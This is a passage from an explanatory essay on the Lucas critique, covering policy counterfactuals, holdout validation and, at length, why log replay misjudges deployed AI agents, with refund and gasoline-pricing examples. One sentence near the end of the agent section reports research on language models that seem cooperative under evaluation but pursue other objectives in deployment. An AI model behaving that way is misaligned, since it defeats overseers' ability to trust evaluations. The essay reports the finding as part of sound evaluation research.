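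Suppose for simplicity that every departure raises prices by the same amount and that the increase lasts, so the C's are all equal and cancel out. Over 48 months, ordinary departures partly offset one another and typically add up to √48, or about 6.9. If the bank instead chooses a departure of 2/3 every month, they add up to 32, and the statistic is 32/6.9, or about 4.6. A departure of that size would not look odd in any single month, but 48 in a row would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

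Leeper and Zha simulated several actions over four years. The last two columns of the table are in standard deviations of ordinary direct effects on output.

| Planned departures | Average money growth in the two regimes | Modesty statistic for output | Expectations-formation effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 a month for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 a month for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 1.61 | −0.63 |
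| 8 a month for 4 months, then none | 3% and 13% | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 2/3 a month for 48 months, with a fast regime that lasts 1 year on average instead of 10 | 3% and 13% | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| 2/3 a month for 48 months | 6.4% and 9.4% | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first case, the action's gain in output after four years is close to zero, because by then people think there is only a 4% chance that the slow regime is still in force. An adviser who knew only the direct effects would predict a gain of nearly 4%.

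In the third case, the same total departure happens within four months. People become almost certain that the regime has changed, but they change their minds again when money growth returns to normal, and after four years the effect on output has mostly gone. A forecast for the first few months would still be badly wrong. In these simulations, a small action that goes on for years makes the forecast less accurate than a large, brief one does, although many economists had expected large actions to be the dangerous ones.

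A high value of the statistic is only a warning that people's beliefs may shift. In the last row, the action is very unusual, yet beliefs hardly move, because the two regimes are so similar that steady, slightly fast growth is no more typical of the other regime. A low value can also mislead, which is the more serious error. The simulations start with people 98% sure of the current regime. Leeper and Zha acknowledge that if people already have doubts, an action that passes the test may be enough to convince them that the regime has changed.

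The statistic also has to cover everything the bank intends to do. Each month in the first row would pass easily if the bank tested it alone, so a bank that tests its decisions one at a time could gradually reach the case where the forecast fails.

When Leeper and Zha applied the test to the Federal Reserve, the policy that looked most cautious scored worst. In September 1990 the Fed's interest rate was 8.20%. Keeping it there for four years gives a statistic of −7.1 for output and −4.5 for prices, because the Fed would have had to depart further and further from its usual behavior as the economy changed. Raising the rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the following three months gives only −0.7 and −1.5. This modest action would still have had large effects. Compared with the Fed's actual path, it raised the estimated chance of a fall in output in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the chance of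 inflation below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%.

Leeper and Zha found broadly similar responses to policy surprises whether or not they included the years after 1979. They concluded that the Fed had either stayed in one regime or moved between regimes too similar to tell apart statistically. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Lubik and Surico's tests often missed a real change in samples of this length.

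Harrison (2014) recommends the same check for forward guidance, in which a central bank announces its likely future interest rates. Economists usually simulate these announcements with models that contain a single regime, so the people in the models cannot start to wonder whether the bank has changed its behavior.

### Building a new rule from old policy news

A central bank that openly adopts a new rule wants people to notice, so the simulation has to change their expectations too. In 1995, Sims and Zha had proposed a method that used only data. It starts with how inflation and interest rates responded to some disturbance, such as an increase in firms' costs, under the old rule. It then adds a surprise change in the interest rate that is just large enough to make the new rule hold in the first year, another surprise in the second year, and so on. The resulting figures fit the new rule, but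 each year the people in the simulation wrongly expect the old rule to return.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found a way around this. Central banks can surprise people about interest rates at different dates. One surprise raises rates for a few months, while another mostly changes what people expect rates to be a year from now. If economists have measured the response to each kind, they can combine the surprises, with all the news arriving at the start, so that the new rule holds in both actual outcomes and people's expectations.

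Suppose a cost increase affects the economy for two years. Under the old rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by 2 points for each point of inflation. An economist wants to know what would happen if it raised the rate by 3 points instead. The first three rows of this table come from data under the old rule. All figures are in percentage points relative to normal.

| | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year | Interest rate, this year | Interest rate, next year |
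|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost increase, old rule | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Surprise one-point increase in this year's rate | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| News of a one-point increase in next year's rate | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost increase, new rule | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Let A be the amount of the first kind of surprise that the economist adds, and B the amount of the second. The new rule has to hold in both years:

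4 + A = 3 × (2 − 0.5A − 1.25B)

2 + B = 3 × (1 − 0.5B)

The second equation gives B = 0.4, and the first then gives A = 0.2. Adding these amounts to the first row of the table produces the last row. The figures come from a small New Keynesian model, and solving that model under the new rule gives the same answer. The economist can get this answer without knowing the model, or even the old rule.

Sims and Zha's method, which uses only the first kind of surprise, would give an interest rate of 4.8 and inflation of 1.6 this year. Those figures also obey the new rule. But people in that simulation don't yet know that next year's rate will be higher than the old rule implies, so the bank has to raise the rate further this year, and inflation still falls by less.

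McKay and Wolf prove that their method works in a large family of models, including the Smets and Wouters model. The main condition is that policy affects people's decisions only through the path they expect the instrument to follow. Wolf, in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, calls this "instrument sufficiency". If people expect an interest rate of 5% next year, they respond the same way whether that rate follows the rule or departs from it. The solar firm meets the condition because it gives a weight of 1 to this year's subsidy, 0.95 to next year's and 0.90 to the following year's, whatever rule the government uses. Researchers could therefore measure the 0.95 directly from the firm's response to news about next year's subsidy, without observing a second regime.

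Lucas's suppliers don't meet this condition, because how they interpret a higher price in their own market depends on how erratic policy has been. How erratic policy is depends on the policy rule, and no expected path of the instrument captures it. McKay and Wolf cite this kind of model as the main exception, along with others in which the policymaker and the public have different information. Their method would therefore fail in the example Lucas used against the Phillips curve.

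The method also requires linearity, meaning that doubling a policy change doubles its effect. This is a reasonable approximation for a somewhat stronger response to inflation. McKay and Wolf advise against using the method for changes that shift the economy's normal state, such as a higher inflation target, and the evidence that firms reprice more often when inflation is high supports their advice.

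In practice the hardest part is finding enough kinds of news. A rule that matters for 40 quarters can require up to 40 different surprises, and McKay and Wolf had two. One, from Christina Romer and David Romer, moves interest rates briefly, and the other, from Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi, moves them more gradually. McKay and Wolf choose the mixture that brings the economy closest to the new rule, and the smaller the remaining gap, the more trustworthy the result. They estimated how a disturbance to investment would have played out under five other monetary policies. The gap was small for most of them, including a rule that targets total money spending in the economy. It was large for a policy of holding the interest rate fixed, because the rate still fell a good deal under the best available mixture. It helped that the disturbance was short-lived, because a more persistent one would have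 required evidence on more persistent changes in interest rates.

Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, admire the theory but deny that economists can recover the necessary responses from data. Once people react to news about many future dates, there are more shocks than data series, so economists can't use the series to separate the shocks. This is a serious problem for anyone inferring the news from output, inflation and interest rates alone. It matters less for the two series that McKay and Wolf used, because their creators used outside evidence, such as the Fed's internal records and financial market movements around its announcements. But each series mixes news about several dates, and economists can't choose the mixture.

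### Where the data run out

By 2026 McKay and Wolf were less optimistic about how much the available surprises cover. In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) reviewed the main series and found that nearly all of them describe fairly short-lived changes in interest rates, even those that economists had labeled as forward guidance. They therefore bring back a structural model for lasting changes, but only to extend the measured responses to longer horizons. The model has to describe how households and firms react to interest rates, but it doesn't have to include the policy rule or the shocks that hit the economy. Critics of DSGE models have found those shocks especially hard to believe.

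Caravello and colleagues compared four models. One has a single representative household, and another has many households with different incomes and savings. The other two are versions of these in which firms and unions pay less attention to the future when they set prices and wages. In those versions, an event s quarters ahead gets only 0.65^s of its normal weight, which is 18% for an event one year away and 0.1% for one four years away.

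All four models fit the measured responses to short-lived changes about equally well. Their predictions for a change in interest rates four years ahead depend much more on how far ahead firms look than on whether the model has one household or many, because inflation reacts much later in the versions with inattentive firms. The data on short-lived changes provide very little information about that 0.65, so Caravello and colleagues took it from the range in earlier research instead of estimating it. The economist with one record of solar subsidies had the same problem with b.

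How much this matters depends on the question. Caravello and colleagues asked how a central bank that cared equally about inflation, output and steady interest rates would have done in the United States between 1960 and 2019. The standard deviation of output falls from 3.05 to between 1.5 and 1.8 in the four models. With the measured responses alone it falls to 2.15, a smaller drop that supports the same conclusion. They found similar agreement for the Great Recession, when such a bank would have wanted interest rates well below zero.

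The inflation that began in 2021 was different because forecasts made that summer implied that it would last. In the two standard models, the bank could have lowered inflation at once by promising higher interest rates later, with little or no loss of output in the short run. In a model with inattentive firms, the same promise would have achieved almost nothing. Which answer is right depends on a feature of behavior that past policy has hardly tested.

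### Fitting a model without the policy it has to predict

Economists can get some evidence on such features by fitting the model to part of their data and checking its predictions against the part they withheld. Many fields choose the withheld records at random. This shows whether a model has picked up patterns that hold beyond the sample or only memorized accidents in it, but not whether those patterns will hold under a new policy, because both parts of the data come from the same regimes.

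The four pairs of a and b for the solar firm show the problem. All of them fit the record from the 50% rule, so each would do equally well on a random tenth of it, but their predictions for the 90% rule run from 1.90 to 6.90 machines. One withheld year under the 90% rule, once the firm knew about it, would be more useful than any number of withheld years under the 50% rule. (In the same way, a random tenth of the retailer's refund claims would consist entirely of claims from customers who expected to send a photograph.)

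Daniel McFadden's forecast for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), the rail network around San Francisco, is the best-known early test on something new. McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, before BART was an option for them, and estimated how much they minded the cost of a trip, the time spent riding and the time spent walking. These weights give each way of traveling a score v for each commuter, and

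chance of choosing an option = exp(v) / sum of exp(v) over all options

If a commuter's scores are 2 for the car and 0 for the bus, the chances of choosing them are 88% and 12%. A train that nobody has ridden can also be scored from its fare and timetable. If its score is −0.5, the chance of choosing the train is 7%, and the chances for the car and the bus fall to 82% and 11%.

In a Nobel lecture in 2000, McFadden compared the predictions with how 631 of the commuters were traveling in 1975. The model had predicted a 6.3% share for BART, and the official forecast had been 15%. The actual share was 6.2%. McFadden acknowledged that the close match was partly luck. Only 39 people in the sample took BART, and chance alone could easily have moved that share by a percentage point. The model was less accurate for the bus, predicting 14.9% against an actual 12.2%. Its formula assumes that a new train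 takes riders from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares, but bus riders may well have been more willing to switch than drivers.

BART was also a fairly mild test of the Lucas critique, because commuters had to compare a new option with familiar ones but didn't have to guess how the railway would respond to them. The test was whether their dislike of walking and waiting would carry over to a new kind of vehicle.

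A randomized trial offers a cleaner comparison because it measures the new policy's effect directly. Todd and Wolpin credit David Wise with first using one for this purpose, in 1985. A housing experiment had offered a rent subsidy to some low-income families but not others. Wise fitted a model of housing demand only to the families without the subsidy, predicted the subsidy's effect on the others, and compared the prediction with the measured effect. Hardly anyone did the same for the next two decades.

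Todd and Wolpin then did so for PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid poor families when their children attended school. It began as a randomized experiment. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), they built a model in which parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether to send their existing children to school. They fitted it to data from the control group and from the treatment group before the payments began, so no family in the data had received the subsidy.

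A model can predict the effect of a school attendance payment that is absent from its data because attending school already costs a family the wages the child could earn. Suppose a child could earn 300 pesos and the program pays 100 pesos for attending school. The family then faces the same choice as an unsubsidized family with 100 pesos more of other income and a child who could earn 200. Differences in income and children's wages among unsubsidized families therefore contain information about the subsidy's effect.

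Todd and Wolpin report that the predicted effects tracked those measured in the experiment. This is good evidence for the model as a whole, but weaker evidence for each of its assumptions. Later analysis of the same experiment found that the grant raised enrollment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would have, which is evidence against the idea that parents treat the two alike. For example, parents may regard conditional money as a message about schooling.

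They also used the model for questions the experiment couldn't answer, such as how the program would affect children's schooling in the long run and whether a different payment schedule would work better. These predictions go beyond the policy they had tested the model on. The model's success at one level of subsidy makes these predictions more believable, but less so for schedules very different from the one tested.

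Few new policies come with an experiment. In *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, Keane and Wolpin (2007) suggested imitating a policy change by fitting a model without data on people who already live under a different policy, then testing it on them. The withheld group has to differ in the policy whose effects the model is supposed to predict. Their model described women's decisions about welfare, for which benefits varied widely between American states. They fitted it to women in five states and withheld those in Texas, where benefits were much lower.

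This takes little work and is often possible, but Texas differs from the other states in more than its benefits, so a failed prediction may have a cause other than the policy. The women in Texas had also lived with low benefits for years, so the comparison tests a prediction about people who have adjusted to their circumstances, not about how people in a generous state would behave in the first year after a cut.

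Withholding the data on treated families in Mexico meant estimating the model without the only direct evidence of how parents respond to a subsidy. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, note that an ideal Bayesian would never leave such evidence out. They would write down every plausible model beforehand and use all the data to choose among them. Real researchers try one version, look at how it fits, and change it, which makes the final version look better than it is. Schorfheide and Wolpin show that withholding data can be worthwhile for that reason. The protection lasts only until researchers use the withheld results to choose the next version of the model.

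## The same argument written for an AI agent

Lucas's two equations also describe a company that deploys an AI agent:

x(t) = G( y(t), λ, η(t) )

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t) )

Here y(t) is the situation the AI agent faces at step t, such as a customer's order history and latest message, and x(t) is its next action, such as approving a refund. λ is the agent's decision rule, and η(t) is any randomness in how it chooses an action. F is the model of the agent's surroundings, which testers fit to old records or build as a simulator. θ(λ) is how counterparties behave toward an agent that follows λ, and it replaces the behavior of households and firms in Lucas's version. The relation between λ and θ is the agent's reaction function.

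A tester who replays old records changes λ in the first equation but keeps the old θ in the second. In most of these records, λ was the decision rule of human staff, and θ was how customers behaved toward those staff. The records therefore show only one point on the reaction function, no matter how many there are.

### A game that looks like a fixed environment

Researchers usually describe an AI agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a) for that action, and a discount factor g between 0 and 1. With g = 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. The value of a decision rule is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. The probabilities and rewards do not depend on the decision rule, so a tester who knows them can calculate the value of any rule.

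A Markov game has several actors, each with its own decision rule and rewards. The next state depends on what all of them do. Suppose the only other actor is a customer, who takes action c in state s with probability m(c | s). The AI agent then faces these transition probabilities:

P_m(s′ | s, a) = sum over c of m(c | s) × P(s′ | s, a, c)

If m stays fixed, the customer is just another source of chance, and the AI agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, however clever the customer is. If m changes with the AI agent's decision rule, each rule has its own P_m, and the P_m that testers fitted to old records is the one for the old rule. Some things stay the same when the rule changes. For example, an approved $40 claim still costs $40.

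*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes in transition probabilities or rewards that occur because other actors adapt to a deployed decision rule. It distinguishes these from changes that would have happened anyway, such as seasonal ones. Research on performative prediction studies predictions that affect what they predict, and its offshoot, performative reinforcement learning, applies the idea to AI agents trained by reward. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most work on training such agents ignores the effect.

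Replacing the log with simulated customers does not help if those customers follow fixed rules. *ADAGE* (2025) makes this point about economic simulations that model each household or firm separately, and cites Lucas for it.

In theory, testers could keep the Markov decision process by adding customers' beliefs about the AI agent to the state. The probabilities would then describe what a customer with given beliefs does and how those beliefs change. But the old records contain only customers who expected to deal with clerks, so testers would have no data for the new states.

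### A loss limit that holds only in the replay

Suppose a false refund claim is worth $40. A customer files one if the expected gain exceeds a personal threshold, which reflects the effort, the guilt and the risk of losing the account. Thresholds are spread evenly across customers from $0 to $1,000. Clerks approve half of the false claims, so the expected gain is $20, and the 2% of customers with thresholds below $20 file one. The retailer loses 0.02 × 0.5 × $40 = $0.40 per customer on average.

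An AI agent would approve every claim, and the retailer will accept the agent if false claims cost less than $1 per customer. In the replay, the same 2% of customers file false claims and all of them get paid, which costs $0.80 per customer, so the agent passes. Once customers know that every claim is approved, they expect to gain $40 from a false one, so 4% of them file and the retailer loses $1.60 per customer.

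| Who handles claims | Approval rate customers expect | Customers who file | Loss per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 2% | $0.40 |
| AI agent, before customers notice | 50% | 2% | $0.80 |
| AI agent, after customers notice | 100% | 4% | $1.60 |

The retailer will also measure the result in the second row during the first weeks after deployment, so early monitoring will seem to confirm the test. A government that raises inflation without telling anyone gets a similar result in its first year.

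Let p be the share of false claims that get approved. Then p is λ, and the share of customers who file, 0.04p, is θ(λ). The loss per customer in use is

0.04p × p × $40 = $1.60 × p²

while the replay always predicts $0.80 × p. Apart from the trivial case of no approvals, the two agree only at p = 0.5, where the records come from. A stricter rule does better than its replay. At p = 0.25 the replay predicts a loss of $0.20, but half of the claimants give up and the loss is $0.10. Someone who knew the distribution of personal costs could calculate that the retailer stays within its limit up to an approval rate of 79%. The replay would pass any rate at all.

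### New situations and new behavior

Log replay can also fail when nobody reacts, because a new decision rule leads the AI agent into situations that the old one rarely reached. Software repair is a good example because program files do not react to a change of model.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) studies AI agents that switch from one language model to another partway through a task, usually to save money. Testers often evaluate such switches by combining recorded outputs from both models. Gonuguntla instead let an agent work on a software bug, rebuilt the files as they stood 30% or 70% of the way through, and had a different model continue from there. As a control, the original model continued from the same point.

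After an early switch from the smaller model to the larger one, the new run matched 3% of the remaining recorded steps before it diverged, compared with 27% in the control. For a switch from the larger model to the smaller one, it matched 8%, compared with 74% in the control. The replay predicted failure for all three switches that led to a correct repair, and the two successes it predicted did not happen. Because the models solved at most 3% of the bugs on their own, there were only five such cases, too few to show how often a replay would favor the wrong model. But the low match rates show that the replay was mostly scoring steps in situations that never arose in the new runs.

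Such errors can change which system looks best. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared ways of giving an AI agent a memory, once with a fixed sequence of events and once with events that depended on the agent's choices. The best-scoring memory differed between the two tests in four of eight comparisons. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each setup had only five runs and the average benefit of memory did not clearly differ between the tests.

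This first problem also includes a customer who answers differently because the AI agent asked a different question. The customer's decision rule, m, is the same, but the agent has created a new situation. Holding the customer's messages fixed can make an agent look worse than it is. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a customer-support study in which at most 8 of 77 tasks that required software tools were completed in replay with fixed customer messages. The scoring also required exact matches to reference actions, so it may have rejected valid solutions.

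Importance weighting can correct for new situations by giving more weight to recorded cases that the new rule would produce more often. With y(i) for the result of case i, the estimate is

estimated result = (1/n) × sum of y(i) × w(i)

w(i) = probability of the recorded action under the new rule / its probability under the old rule

Suppose clerks choose at random, giving cash refunds in 80% of cases and store credit in 20%. Cash cases cost $30 on average and credit cases $20, for an overall average of $28. An AI agent would offer credit in 60% of cases and cash in 40%. Each recorded credit case then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each cash case 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which gives an estimated average cost of $24 under the agent.

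The old rule must sometimes have taken each action that the new one would take. If clerks never offered credit, weighting the records can't supply the missing cases. For a task with several steps, testers multiply the ratios from all the steps together, and the number of usable records falls quickly. If the old rule tossed a coin between two actions and the new rule always takes the first, only one record in 1,024 is usable after ten steps, and about one in a million after 20. Gonuguntla adds that AI agents act by writing text, and the old model gives almost no probability to most of what a new one would write. Zhang points out that the records must include whatever influenced the later decisions.

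The method can be very accurate with enough deliberate randomness. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a test on the search engine Bing, where an ad needs a minimum score to appear above the search results instead of beside them. The researchers multiplied this minimum by a random factor, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million pages over five weeks. They used these records to estimate how the number of ads, clicks and revenue would change if the minimum were about 18% lower. They also ran a separate set of pages with the lower minimum, and the results closely matched the estimates.

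This match does not show that advertisers would leave their bids alone after a permanent change. The researchers assigned settings to individual pages, regardless of who viewed them, so no advertiser could single out the pages with the lower minimum and bid differently for them. They chose this design to learn what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions." They also advised measuring user and advertiser satisfaction, since small effects from many pages can add up within weeks.

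For the false refund claims, importance weighting gives the same wrong answer as the replay. Clerks approved half of the claims, so each approved claim gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each rejected one a weight of 0, which turns the recorded loss of $0.40 into $0.80. With a million customers, the standard error of this estimate is less than $0.01, but the estimate is $0.80 too low.

The weights are wrong because they include only the AI agent's side of the interaction. A correct weight would be

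(AI agent's action: new probability / old probability) × (customer's action: new probability / old probability)

Importance weighting leaves out the second ratio, which equals 1 if customers don't react. For customers who file a false claim, it is 4%/2% = 2, so their correct weight is 4, which turns the recorded $0.40 into the true $1.60. But the 4% comes from the reaction function, and the clerks' records do not contain it.

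In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) calculate a correction of this kind using a model of how people respond. In their example, a bank tells rejected applicants about several changes that would improve their chances, such as paying off debt, and records each application before and after this advice. From the changes applicants choose, the bank can infer how difficult each change is for them and predict how they would respond to another lending rule. The method worked in simulations where most applicants behaved as the model assumes, but it produced wrong estimates when Vo and colleagues gave it the wrong values for difficulty. These values are structural parameters, so the method applies Lucas and Sargent's remedy on a smaller scale.

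### How much damage a small reaction can do

Even without knowing the reaction function, testers might be able to argue that counterparties won't change much. Let e be the largest share of probability that moves from some next states to others when the new rule comes into force, whatever the current state. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and R and that the reward for each state and action stays the same. Then the value of the AI agent's decision rule changes by at most

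g × e × R / (1 − g)²

This follows from the simulation lemma. At any step, the probability that the AI agent ends up somewhere the test did not predict is at most e. At worst, the agent then loses all its future rewards, which are worth up to R/(1 − g) and begin one step later, so the expected loss is at most g × e × R/(1 − g). The same can happen at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses divides this bound by 1 − g again.

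At g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 99R. The AI agent could earn at most 100R, so a certificate based on this bound would rule out almost nothing.

The bound is too pessimistic because it goes on charging for new errors after a run has already lost everything. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact worst case, which for unchanged rewards is

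R/(1 − g) − R/(1 − g(1 − e))

or about 49.7R in this example. To see how a 1% change can do so much damage, suppose that in the old records a customer brings in R every month and never leaves. Under the AI agent, each customer has a 1% chance per month of leaving for good. The value of a customer then falls from 100R to 50.3R, although in any one month 99% of customers behave exactly as before.

| Discount factor g | Most the AI agent could earn | Simple bound at e = 0.01 | Exact worst case at e = 0.01 |
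|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10R | 0.9R | 0.83R |
| 0.99 | 100R | 99R | 49.7R |
| 0.999 | 1,000R | 9,990R | 909R |

The first row shows that the bound can be useful when only the near future matters. Similarly, for a task that ends after ten steps, the worst-case loss is about 0.44R out of 10R. Losses are also smaller if customers who leave tend to come back. A company can therefore get a meaningful guarantee for brief tasks with reversible mistakes, but probably not for an AI agent that manages customer relationships for years.

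For a single decision, the bound is e × R. In the refund example, the share of customers who file rises from 2% to 4%, so e is 0.02, and each claim costs $40, so R is $40. The bound is therefore $0.80, which equals the difference between the replay and the result in use. Even this small shift of two percentage points is enough to break a $1 limit. To use the bound, the retailer would have to know beforehand that the shift would be no more than half a point, and it can't learn this from the clerks' records.

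### Higher scores and worse results

Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between an AI agent's performance on historical data and its performance in use the train-test-deploy gap. They also describe a more serious problem, in which improving the first makes the second worse. If J(train) is the value of a decision rule on past data and J(deploy) is its value in use, a rule is self-undermining when

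∇J(train) · ∇J(deploy) < 0

The symbol ∇ is the direction in which small changes to the rule raise the value fastest. The condition means that a small step in the direction that is best according to past data lowers the value in use.

In the refund example, suppose each percentage point added to the approval rate saves the retailer 1.2 cents per customer in staff time. In the replay, raising the rate one point from the clerks' 50% costs 0.8 cents in false claims, for a net gain of 0.4 cents. In use, the same increase costs another 0.8 cents because more customers file claims, so the retailer loses 0.4 cents.

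A training program that followed the replay would keep raising the approval rate until it reached 100%. According to the replay, this would increase the net gain from $0.20 per customer to $0.40, but it would actually produce a loss of $0.40 per customer. The best approval rate is 37.5%, so the program would be moving in the wrong direction from the start.

Trivedi and colleagues state four conditions under which this happens:

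- Counterparties respond to the decision rule in the way that is best for them.
- Their responses change smoothly as the rule changes.
- An improvement on past data would carry over if counterparties did not react.
- Their reactions harm the company that deployed the AI agent.

They conclude that a decision rule is self-undermining if these conditions hold and counterparties react strongly enough. But a strong reaction can help as well as harm. Suppose the AI agent becomes better at spotting false claims without needing extra staff time. Its score on past data improves, fewer customers file claims, and it does better in use than the replay predicted. A stronger reaction would help it even more. The fourth condition therefore has to mean that each improvement on past data makes counterparties react in a harmful way, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the refund example, leniency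 meets this condition but better detection does not.

A large gap doesn't necessarily make deployment a mistake either. If each point of approval saved 3 cents instead of 1.2, approving every claim would net $1.40 per customer, compared with $1.10 under the clerks. The replay's estimate would have been $2.20. The retailer would be right to deploy the AI agent for its savings, even though doing so would break the $1 limit on false claims.

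Some of the evidence Trivedi and colleagues offer is also weaker than their definition requires. They cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation became worse at finding their own way, and describe this and similar cases as the empirical signature of self-undermining. These cases show that people change after a system is introduced, but a driver who can no longer manage without navigation software does not make its directions worse, and may use it more.

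Trivedi and colleagues doubt that developers can solve the problem by predicting how others will adapt, because no past data describe a world in which the new system operates at scale, counterparties may respond to the predictions themselves, and there are too many counterparties to model. Marschak and Lucas faced the first difficulty, and Todd and Wolpin's forecast for the Mexican school subsidy shows that it can sometimes be overcome. The other two seem more serious for AI agents that deal with one another, since each agent may be changing in response to the others.

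The AI agent's own behavior may also depend on whether it is being tested. Trivedi and colleagues cite research on language models that appear cooperative during evaluation but pursue other objectives in deployment.

### One company is not a government

A government sets taxes for everyone in the country, while most companies deal with people who have alternatives. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a company's performative power as its ability to change the behavior of the people who use its system. In the paper's model, monopolies have the most of this power, and competition and outside options reduce it. A company with very little of it can do no better than optimize on current data, so log replay may be good enough.

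But even when a company has little influence over how people behave, its mix of customers can change a lot. If one small retailer approves every claim while its competitors ask for proof, it may attract dishonest customers from all of them. The government's population is more or less fixed by comparison. The replay is least reliable for a small retailer when its new rule is much more generous than its competitors' rules.

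Many counterparties will also take a long time to notice the change, or never notice it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the same defense for using past data to study modest policy changes. A company that changes only the wording of its replies can probably rely on this defense too.

For the refund claims, the argument is weaker than it first appears. Only customers with personal costs between $20 and $40 change their behavior, and they make up 2% of all customers. The loss passes $1 once a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all customers, learn the new rule. A retailer with 200,000 customers would break its limit if 1,000 people in this group learned the rule, even if everyone else remained unaware. Surveys showing that the average customer doesn't know how the AI agent decides would therefore be little reassurance, especially since the people with the most to gain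 are also the most likely to find out.

A company has some advantages over an economist who studies a central bank. It can run its AI agent's decision rule on any input, whereas economists had to estimate the Federal Reserve's rule from a few decades of interest rates. It can also start with a small pilot, though the pilot won't show how customers react to the new rule if they don't learn about it before the pilot ends.

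In other ways the problem is worse for AI agents than for governments. A thousand copies of an AI agent share one decision rule, so a customer who finds a weakness can use it against all of them and tell others how, whereas a trick that works on one human clerk may fail on the next. Counterparties can also easily test an AI agent by sending it many slightly different requests, which nobody can do with a central bank.

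Some counterparties are programs, which can adapt much faster than the households and firms in Lucas's examples and may respond within a single conversation. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents that bargain, trade and try to persuade one another do better with extra information about an opponent's pattern of play. They could not replay the same opponent in the same situation against an agent with that information and one without it.

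Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the two versions in a simulator they had written and in live games. In 18,000 simulated bargaining cases, the extra information lowered the score by 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.05. In the 38 live bargaining games that met their criteria, the informed version finished 2.5 percentile points higher, with an uncertainty range from 13 points lower to 19 points higher. The simulation gave a precise estimate, but only for opponents whose behavior they had specified. Opponents in the live games could adapt, but there were too few games to show which version was better.

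## Measured reactions to deployed algorithms

Old records don't contain the reaction function, but researchers have measured parts of it. Some compared places with and without a new system, and others told randomly chosen people that an AI would be dealing with them. These studies are few, and their results range from no reaction to a rise in profit margins of more than a third.

### Pricing software at gasoline stations

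Since 2013, German gasoline stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. Drivers see the prices in apps, and so do rival stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. The software learns from past prices, costs and sales. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. (A station's margin is what remains of the retail price after taxes and the wholesale price.)

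No public record shows which stations use the software, so an earlier version of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it followed a rival. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. This gave 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the changes fell in the spring and summer of 2017. Stations that began changing prices at a different rate went from six price changes a day to nine.

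The table shows their estimates for postal codes with exactly two stations, from 2016 to 2018. Without the software, the average margin was 8.4 cents per liter.

| Who uses the software | Change in average margin, cents per liter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two stations | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both stations | +3.2 | 1.2 |
| Both, first six months | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | 0.6 |
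| Both, after a year or more | +3.9 | 1.8 |

The margin rose by 38% when both stations adopted the pricing software. When only one did, there was no measurable change in the market's average margin or in the margin of the station still pricing by hand. A chain that tested the software against rivals who priced by hand would therefore have learned almost nothing about its effect once those rivals bought it too. Even a six-month trial in which both stations used the software would have missed most of the effect.

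The software seems to have made price cuts pointless. After both stations adopted it, the chance that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no such rise for price increases. The more expensive station undercut its rival on about 10% of days in markets without the software, but almost never did so after both stations adopted it.

Assad and colleagues think the delay reflects learning. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and others, pricing algorithms needed about 500,000 rounds before their profits rose much, which is at least a year if a round lasts a few minutes. If the software had never learned to compete, margins should have been high from the start and perhaps fallen later. The argument is reasonable, but human cartels in vitamins and bread also took a long time to raise prices. Station owners may also have adjusted the software's settings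 during that year, which the price records can't rule out.

The main doubt is whether adoption caused the increase in margins. A plain comparison of stations before and after adoption, with the usual statistical controls, shows almost no change. The increase appears only when the economists predict each station's adoption from something else, mainly the share of its brand's other stations that adopted. This approach is reasonable because stations may adopt in response to local conditions that also affect margins. But using brand share could mislead if brands that supported the software also changed their pricing strategy in other ways. Such a change should also have raised margins at stations without a local competitor, but average margins there did not clearly change. The increase also appears when the economists predict adoption from local broadband service instead, so the explanation based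 on competition still looks better.

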